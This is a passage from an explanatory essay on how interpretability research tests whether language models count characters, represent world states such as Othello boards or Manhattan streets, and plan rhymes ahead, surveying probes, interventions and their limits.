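
The curves let the network detect the point where the space runs out. If it stored each number as a distance along a straight line, comparing the count with the width would amount to multiplying them, and the product would grow steadily without marking that point. Several parts of the attention mechanism rotate the curves by different amounts, because one part alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

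Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the activity in the six dimensions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts, they could change whether the model broke the line.

The study also shows how a successful probe can mislead. A simple linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Someone who stopped there might have wrongly concluded that the network stores the count along a straight line. The researchers had started with probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the network doesn't represent separately.

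Their account then led the researchers to a new kind of error in the model. The parts of the attention mechanism that attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. When the researchers put "@@" into the sentence about aluminium without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from computer code.

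This error bears on whether the network *represents* the count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can get the property wrong. The probes and interventions support the first two conditions. The effect of "@@" suggests that the third also holds, since the network behaves as if it had miscounted.

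"It predicts the next token" correctly describes the problem the network solves here, but nobody could have used that description to predict the trouble with "@@".

But Gurnee and colleagues chose a task the model does very well, because they expected such tasks to have clearer mechanisms. They did not work out how the network estimates the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token. They also knew in advance to look for something like a count. They call the result an existence proof rather than a general recipe, and it gives little reason to expect an equally tidy mechanism when a model writes a legal argument.

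### Do such descriptions come too cheaply?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still object that, with enough freedom of interpretation, anyone can find any algorithm in anything. Hilary Putnam made this objection about computation in general in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock's physical state changes from moment to moment. Someone could label its state at noon "reading 2, 3 and 4", its state a second later "holding the sum 5", and its state a second after that "answering 9". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the steps of (2 + 3) + 4. With different labels, the same three states would match any other computation of that length.

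David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels cover only what actually happened. A system that adds must also be disposed to go through different states and give a different answer if the numbers change. Chalmers showed that this condition is not quite enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for simple computations that take no input. The clock and dial provide enough different states to label. He therefore required that the separate quantities in a computation correspond to separate parts of the physical system, with the right causal relations between them.

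Interchange interventions test for such relations. Nothing in the rock corresponds to a sum that one could replace with 2 to make the rock "answer" 6. Geiger and colleagues present causal abstraction as a precise version of this kind of reply.

A powerful probe might also learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer off the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check for this. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to recover the labels. Since the labels follow no rule, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does almost as well on random labels as on real parts of speech, its success on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network.

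Causal abstraction has a similar problem. In trained networks, a quantity such as a sum is usually spread across many neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers could not match groups of its neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm until they allowed a rotation, which describes the same activity along new axes. But once a rotation is allowed, it is unclear why more complicated mappings should be ruled out.

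Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The proof relies on further assumptions, which they consider reasonable for language models. The most important is that different inputs produce different activity at every layer. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the activity and supply whatever values the algorithm needs.

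Sutter and colleagues went further in their experiments than in their proof, because they also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. One task was to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order of the names, then chooses which one comes next. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the match came from the mapping, much as the match in Putnam's rock example came from his labels.

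Researchers have several ways to restrict the mapping:

| Restriction | Reason for it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear mappings, such as rotations | In the largest model tested, they came close to perfect agreement only after full training | Some networks may store information in other ways |
| Weigh the accuracy of a mapping against its complexity | A complicated mapping can solve the task itself | Nobody has a principled rate of exchange |
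| Test the mapping on new kinds of input | With names absent from its training, the flexible mapping did badly | Someone has to decide which inputs count as new |
| Try the same method on an untrained network or random labels | Success there shows that the method is too permissive | It doesn't show which of several acceptable mappings is right |

The Texas and line-break experiments provide stronger evidence than the unrestricted mappings do. Lindsey and colleagues trained their replacement model to reproduce the network's activity, not to make a swap produce "Sacramento". Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activity at each count and changed it within a small linear space. Neither method allowed the unrestricted mappings that the proof requires.

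Still, the linear restriction rests on an assumption about how networks store information. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a non-linear representation with a causal role in a pretrained large language model, but researchers have found one in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results make the linear assumption look attractive but that they can't formally justify it. In some of their tests, even a linear mapping agreed with the algorithm more often than the network got the right answer, so it too may have performed part of the computation itself. They recommend deciding case by case.

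Two descriptions can also be equally faithful even if one makes the network easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues could describe the character count with ten separate features or with one continuous curve. They prefer the curve because it makes the rotation easy to see, and they call the extra complexity of the ten-feature description a "complexity tax".

Even when the mapping is settled, we still have to choose which algorithm to use to describe the network. For example, a network might add three digits correctly except that it treats 7 + 8 as 14. The algorithm (a + b) + c gives the same answers as the network on 990 of the 1,000 inputs, and under this description the other ten answers are mistakes. A longer algorithm that includes the exception matches the network on all 1,000, so none of the answers are mistakes. On a strict reading of causal abstraction, the network implements the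 longer algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may still explain more, for instance if it leads to better predictions or if the larger system treats the wrong answers as errors to correct. Anyone who says the network makes a mistake in addition has already chosen the simpler algorithm, and interventions on the network can't settle that choice.

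## How far models represent the world their text describes

The character count that predicts a line break is a fact about the text itself. Some people claim that language models also represent the things that text describes, such as a city, a board game or a planet. They say that a language model has a world model, meaning an internal representation of a domain's state and rules that it uses to produce its outputs.

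The phrase covers claims of very different strength. For a model trained on records of chess games, they would be:

- it encodes facts about the domain, for example that the square c4 is next to c5
- it tracks the current state, so that after 20 moves its internal activity indicates which piece stands where
- it has learned the rules that turn one state into the next, in a form that works for any position

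One claim can be true without the others. A printed street map encodes facts about Manhattan but doesn't track a taxi's position. A passenger can follow a taxi's progress along familiar streets without knowing which turns are legal elsewhere. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish three kinds of understanding, but they put facts and the tracking of changes in one tier, below the grasp of principles. This section separates them because a fact can be stored in the weights, which stay fixed after training, while a state changes with every move.

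The claim that models represent facts about the world is easier to support than the claims that they represent its states or rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a fact about geography when it steps from Dallas to Texas. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that found a geometric match between BERT's internal activity and a standard three-dimensional colour space, though BERT had learned only from text.

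### Why prediction rewards tracking a hidden state

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a text source with a hidden state. The source repeats a three-step cycle, printing 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 by coin toss. The text doesn't label the steps. Someone who ignores the cycle can only give each symbol a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Predicting from the previous symbol alone lowers the loss to 0.64. Someone who has worked out the current step predicts two symbols in three with certainty, and the average loss falls to 0.23.

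Good prediction also requires tracking distinctions that make no difference to the next symbol. Suppose a sequence repeats 0, 1 and the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and a reader joins partway through. If she sees 0 and then 1, the coin toss must come next. If she sees 1 and then 0, either could be the coin toss, and the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, while in the second it is 1 with probability 0.75.

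An ideal reader would keep a probability for each hidden state and revise it after every symbol:

new P(state) = sum over old states of [old P(old state) × P(symbol and new state | old state)], rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one

Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state, a mathematical term that doesn't imply that anyone holds a belief. They trained small transformers on sources of this kind and looked for the belief states in the networks' activity. One source had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and plotting all the points produces a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activity values to the triangle reproduced the fractal, even for the 80 per cent of inputs they hadn't used to fit the map. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the same method put every point near the triangle's centre.

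A second source produces two random bits, then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-symbol probabilities (0.31). The network had therefore kept information about later symbols that it did not need to predict the next one. The researchers found this information only by combining activity from all the layers, because the last layer alone no longer contained it.

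These results are good evidence that training on prediction can make a network encode hidden states, but a linear map can't show that the network uses them. The sources were also tiny, and the researchers had written a complete list of their hidden states, which nobody could do for English prose.

### A board that nobody described

The best-known experiments on world models, from 2022 and 2023, used small networks trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs, but a reader has to work out each disc's current colour.

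Li and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and nothing in its input described the board, the discs or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games and 5.17 per cent after training on championship games, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the random training games. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

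They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The best two-layer probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The second result is more impressive because the network can't have memorised moves for those boards.

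Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes had been trained to classify discs by colour. The network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which changes with every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on up to 99.6 per cent of squares, while those for black, white and empty reached only 75 per cent. Interventions also became simpler, because adding one direction to the activity was enough to change a disc's encoded owner. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

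Later studies extended the result to other networks and another game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in relating the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) applied the approach to chess. His model tracked the board and also estimated the players' skill, which the board does not show. Skill is a hidden state in the same sense as the step in the coin-toss cycle, because weak and strong players often make different moves from the same position.

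### Correct directions from an incoherent map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A program that always gives every column the same probability will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are seldom full. They also prove that a model whose set of allowed next tokens is *always* right has recovered the whole system of states and rules, but being nearly always right guarantees much less.

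"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should pick out the continuations that are possible from one state but not the other. The paper applies these tests to transformers trained on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and the larger transformers had 1.5 billion weights. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, as if traffic varied, and a third from random wandering.

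| Training routes | Valid routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid routes when 10% of turns are forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with varied traffic | 96% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The model trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time for journeys it had not seen. But replacing 1 per cent of its turns with other legal turns cut the share of its routes that were valid to 69 per cent. A driver with an accurate map would work out a new route from wherever the detour ended.

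Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions, adding an imaginary street only when a route could not fit the real ones. For the model trained on random routes, the map included streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. This suggests that occasional wrong turns by a model with a good map would not explain the distortions.

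The evidence against the two models trained on shortest routes is strong, because the tests and the detours both count against them. The evidence is less clear for the model trained on random routes. It failed the same-state test half the time, yet it handled detours almost perfectly until they made up most of the turns, and even with 75 per cent of turns replaced, 74 per cent of its routes were valid. The same-state test is strict, because a pair of sequences fails if any of 30 continuations sampled after one sequence includes a turn with a probability below 1 per cent after the other. When the researchers lowered the threshold to one in 10,000, the model's score rose to 79 per cent, and it still told different states apart 97 per cent of the time.

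The training routes seem to matter more than whether a probe can find the current position. Efficient routes include few of the ways to reach each corner. The same tests on Othello-GPT support this explanation. The version trained on random games passed the same-state test 98 per cent of the time and kept making legal moves when the researchers replaced some of its moves. The version trained on championship games almost never passed, and when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of its moves, only 5 per cent of its games remained legal throughout. Experts avoid most of the positions that random play produces, so a model can learn less about the rules from their games.

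### One algorithm or many local rules

Even a network that tracks the Othello board may not do so by one general method. A program would normally replay the game, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this in a single pass, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer at which a probe could read the whole board. Their explanation is that the network contains several mechanisms. Late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, a simpler test of the surrounding discs may be enough. The board representation still affected late moves, since when it was edited, the network's predictions matched the edited board with only 0.11 errors per position.

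*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT described its computations as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. One heuristic might apply to a single square and a single pattern of nearby discs, with separate heuristics for the same pattern elsewhere. Together they could give the right board in nearly every game. The network would then track the state of the board, but it would represent the rules of Othello only as a long list of cases, and it could get a case that training had covered poorly wrong while still getting the others right.

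Networks don't always end up with such a list. Beckmann and Queloz describe "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then abruptly starts to answer new ones correctly, usually while becoming simpler inside.

Vafa and colleagues also suggest that the Othello networks learn enough of the board to determine the legal next moves, rather than the full board. When they trained one network further to output the board, its incorrect boards often allowed the same next moves as the true ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found the same bias with linear probes. The probes were more accurate on squares that affected which moves were legal next than on the other squares, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They still did better than chance on the other squares.

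To explain this, Rofin and colleagues retrained the network and split each weight update into three parts. The part that improved the next prediction clearly helped the network represent the relevant squares but had no detectable effect on the irrelevant ones. The other two parts helped it represent the irrelevant squares. One came from improving predictions at later positions, which use activity from earlier ones. The other came from applying the same weights at every position, so that a computation learned where a square matters also runs where it doesn't. The next-token objective therefore favours a board representation that is accurate where it affects the coming move and less reliable elsewhere. This fits both the successful probes and the failures in stricter tests.

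### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton's laws explained why the orbits had that shape, and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the laws behind them. Their network had 109 million weights and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. It predicted positions almost perfectly in systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999.

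They then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula matching the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the program found Newton's law every time.

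A network can predict these orbits without representing force, since the simulated planets don't affect one another and each follows an ellipse. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier star, so the training data contained little information about mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by supplying two true values from each test system in the force experiment, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but its answers still didn't follow an inverse-square law.

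The study therefore shows that near-perfect prediction of orbits doesn't establish that a network has learned Newton's law, but it leaves open whether the network has learned something like Kepler's ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines the network's failure to learn Newton's law and describes the cause as unclear. The network's design may be part of the cause, since Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion.

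Further training shows whether a representation helps with a new task, which an intervention does not. In Othello, whether it helped depended on the task. When Vafa and colleagues gave boards arbitrary labels, prior training on moves didn't make the transformer better at treating matching boards alike. But prior training did raise its accuracy at saying which colour had more discs, from 75 to 96 per cent. This is hard to explain unless the network had already learned something useful about the board.

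### Tests on full-size language models

Most of these networks were trained from scratch on a single domain. A commercial language model is trained on text about many domains and usually receives further training, so its results could be better or worse. The few direct tests of commercial models mostly show the same combination of good performance and weak consistency.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave eight language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave the models pairs of clue lists that were worded differently but left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether each of five further statements was consistent with each list. A model passed a pair only if its answers for the two lists matched on all five statements. GPT-4 passed 21 per cent of the pairs, and the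 eight models ranged from 8 to 53 per cent. If mismatches were independent, GPT-4's answers would have matched on about 73 per cent of individual statements, which is less dramatic than 21 per cent but still poor for a model that solved every complete puzzle.

The 2025 study included a small test of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 forces. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't explain what they were. In the published example, the sun is at the origin, and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying the outcome by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, and another known point gives the same number. If the outcome follows an inverse-square law, its value at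 the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), should be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were not Newton's law. Physics textbooks state that law many times, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied to an unlabelled column of numbers. The test also covered only five systems, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. The result justifies testing current models in the same way, but not assuming that they would fail.

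Yuan and Søgaard, by contrast, found that their larger models did learn the Othello board. But those models were trained on Othello moves, so the study shows what such networks can learn about one game, not how well a chatbot tracks a board, a contract negotiation or the plot of a novel described in a conversation.

### What to expect in unfamiliar cases

When researchers find that a model uses a fact it encodes, they have reason to expect it to use that fact in similar contexts. The Texas experiment, for example, gives some reason to expect correct answers about the capitals of other states, but no reason to think that the model could keep track of a traveller through 30 changes of train. A model may likewise be able to quote the law of gravitation but fail to apply it to a list of measurements.

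If a model's activity follows the state of a domain, and interventions on that activity change its output correctly, then the model should cope with new sequences that lead to states like those in its training. Othello-GPT did so even when its training left out a quarter of all possible games. Tests are needed to show how far this ability extends beyond familiar states. Othello-GPT chose correct moves even on boards that cannot occur in a real game. The model trained on shortest taxi routes broke down after a few legal but inefficient turns, although a probe could find its position nine times in ten.

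Only evidence that a model has learned the rules would justify expecting it to succeed in any state the rules cover and on new questions about the same quantities. The Othello network trained on random games comes closest to providing this evidence for the rules of legal play. Its success with altered games is good evidence that it will continue an unusual game legally. But if it relies on many local rules, a rare pattern of discs could still lead it to make an illegal move, and its legal moves are no evidence that it could choose winning ones.

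Someone who says that a language model "has a world model" of Manhattan should be able to say what that implies about its directions after a taxi takes a wrong turn. We can infer very little about this from a long record of correct routes. A probe that locates the taxi adds some support. The most relevant test is to force wrong turns at many places, in ways that the training routes didn't include, and see whether the directions still lead to the destination.

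## Whether models plan beyond the next token

An Othello network represents the current board, whereas a plan concerns something that isn't there yet, such as the last word of a line the model has just begun. A language model plans if it represents a later token or goal in advance and uses that representation to choose the tokens leading to it. It improvises if it chooses each token to suit the text so far and doesn't work out how the line will end until it gets there.

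Planning and improvising can produce the same words. A poet can choose a rhyme and write the line towards it, or start the line and look for a rhyme near the end, and the finished couplet may not show which she did. Researchers therefore have to look for planning inside the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning as having two parts, forward and backward, both of which must be present. In forward planning, an early representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one.

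A model can represent a word it will write later without that word influencing the ones before it. When it has read "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not shaped the word in between. A successful probe is even weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting in twos takes no plan.

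### Why training on single tokens can reward looking ahead

As in Rofin and colleagues' Othello network, pretraining adjusts the computation at each position to reduce errors on later tokens as well as on the next one:

effect of activity at position i on total loss = effect on loss at i + effect on loss at i + 1 + effect on loss at i + 2 + …

Only the first term of the sum concerns the next token. At the line break in a couplet, knowing the rhyme may not help a network predict the first word of the new line, but training can still favour working out the rhyme early and storing it, because it helps predict the word at the end of the line.

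A network may also hold useful information early by accident, because whatever helps predict the next token often helps with later ones. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine tried to distinguish this from learned preparation in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, trained so that errors on later tokens could not adjust the computation at earlier positions. On an artificial task where preparation helped, ordinary training clearly taught the network to prepare. On ordinary text, the results fitted the accidental explanation better, though the amount of preparation grew with model size.

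Later errors explain why a network might store a word early, but not why it would choose the words in between to suit it. Human writing supplies a reason. Someone who writes "an accountant" has already chosen the noun when she writes "an", so a good prediction of the article depends on a guess about the noun:

P("an") = sum over possible nouns of P(noun) × P("an" | noun)

Hanna and Ameisen built a test from 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", of which 105 call for "an". A model that used only these proportions would give "an" a probability of 0.23, so its loss would be 1.47 whenever "an" was correct. A model that gave "accountant" a 90 per cent probability of being the noun that follows would have a loss of about 0.11 on "an". Predicting a later word can therefore lower the loss on the next token.

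But this reward is small and occasional, and Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. A wrong prediction during pretraining also doesn't change the text that follows. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees "an" before it has to predict the noun. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, which may put more pressure on it to plan, though Hanna and Ameisen did not test this.

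### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, because it fit the sound and meaning of the text.

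The tracing method used on the Dallas prompt led back to the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. Both sets of features were active at once, so the model had not yet selected a single word.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model. It ended the line with "habit" and changed the construction as well, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit". The tracing suggests that the new line lacks a comparison because the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before comparisons, and these in turn had promoted the word "like".

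They also tested when the plan mattered. Working on one token at a time, they suppressed both candidates and switched on a feature for "green" found in a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

This one couplet meets both parts of the definition. To test whether the result generalised, Lindsey and colleagues switched on the "rabbit" or "green" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" feature gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it introduces a meadow for "green" to describe. One of the published lines with "rabbit" inserted ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may partly represent the animal, not only the word.

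The 70 per cent figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, but did not give the number of poems. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or their replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

### Where other models keep the rhyme

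Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment, because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they added a steering vector to its activity at a single token at the end of the first line:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

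Maar and colleagues computed the averages from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and tested the steering on 20 more, generating 50 second lines for each. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without it. Only the models that rhymed worst, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B, fell well short of this. The researchers conclude that hidden planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

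That conclusion depends on what the steering changed. In most models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Any model that has read "brick" must encode its sound there, so steering at that word may work like changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt. A model that improvised the next line could still look back for the new rhyme when it needed one. Haiku's features were at the line break and represented specific words that were not in the prompt. Steering at the line break had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

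Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes at the line break did far better, and in the largest model of each family they clearly outperformed probes at the next position. Judging by the probes alone, all three of the largest models might be planning at the line break.

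Ma and Rui then inserted activity recorded from a similar line with a different ending, "fear" instead of "fright" for example, and counted how often the second line took the inserted rhyme. These are the results when they replaced the activity at every layer:

| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
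| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. About halfway through its layers, five parts of its attention mechanism copy the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break, and later tokens get it from there. The other models hold much of the same information at the line break, but their later tokens get the rhyme from the original word. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but no other model scored above 7 per cent at the line break.

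Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between holding information and using it. They gave models the opening of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the request predicted the animal fairly well. But replacing all the activity at that token with activity from a request that had led to a different animal made the model switch to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The sentences also showed little sign of planning, because they described the animals with words like "small" and "curious", which fit almost any animal.

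### Whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme

Moving the rhyme tests only forward planning. To test the other part of the definition, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the ending. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every trick" with "trick" or a word that rhymes with it more often than chance, the earlier words in the line already favored that rhyme.

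All 23 models passed, and lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The comparison with steered lines matters because a poem about darkness may lead to "night" through its subject alone. Steering changed the rhyme but kept the first line, and therefore the subject, the same.

Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Using 985 first lines, they turned down the models' features for one rhyme sound and turned up those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the 14B model normally rhymes about 60 per cent of the time.

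The measure of steering's effect on the words in between was the number of tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. Steering made the lines diverge sooner than random sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but it had no more effect than random sampling in the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

But the different words in a steered line may not make the new rhyme easier to reach. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about as often from either line. They conclude that Qwen-3 models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning.

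Slight preparation for a rhyme could pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, which left the words leading up to the rhyme as the only clue to it, so even slight preparation in those words could show. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering still supplied the rhyme, which may have been enough to produce it after almost any words.

The deletion test also doesn't show when preparation begins. In the line about enduring "every trick", steering replaced those two words with "sun and rain", and a model could turn towards "rain" only two words before reaching it. Other findings suggest that such late preparation is common. Hanna and Ameisen traced the larger Qwen-3 models and found that they usually did little planning at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that mark an approaching line ending made the model attend to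 the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. In a few couplets, though, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two parts of the attention mechanism that carried most of the steering effect in the examples they analysed, and these too mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Haiku's carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later word and passed a further test. Suppressing the feature had to remove that later word, change the next token and change at least one word in between. No feature met these criteria at any point in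 the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". This is only one couplet, but it shows that a model can write an apt rhyme without the kind of plan found in Haiku.

| Study | Models | Does early activity determine the rhyme? | Does it prepare the words in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, from the line break | Yes, in the published examples |
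| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No, in one couplet | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Yes, mostly from the word to be rhymed | Yes, to some extent in every model |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes, in the 8B and 14B models | The words change, but suit the new rhyme no better |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | From the line break only in Gemma-3 27B | Not tested |

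These studies differ more in how they define planning than in what they find the models do. Nearly all the models plan forward if encoding the sound of a word that needs a rhyme is enough. If planning requires choosing a later word before starting the line, the evidence supports it for Haiku in some of its poems, and perhaps for Gemma-3 27B, which at the line break already encodes at least the sound of the coming word.

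### Plans for the next few tokens

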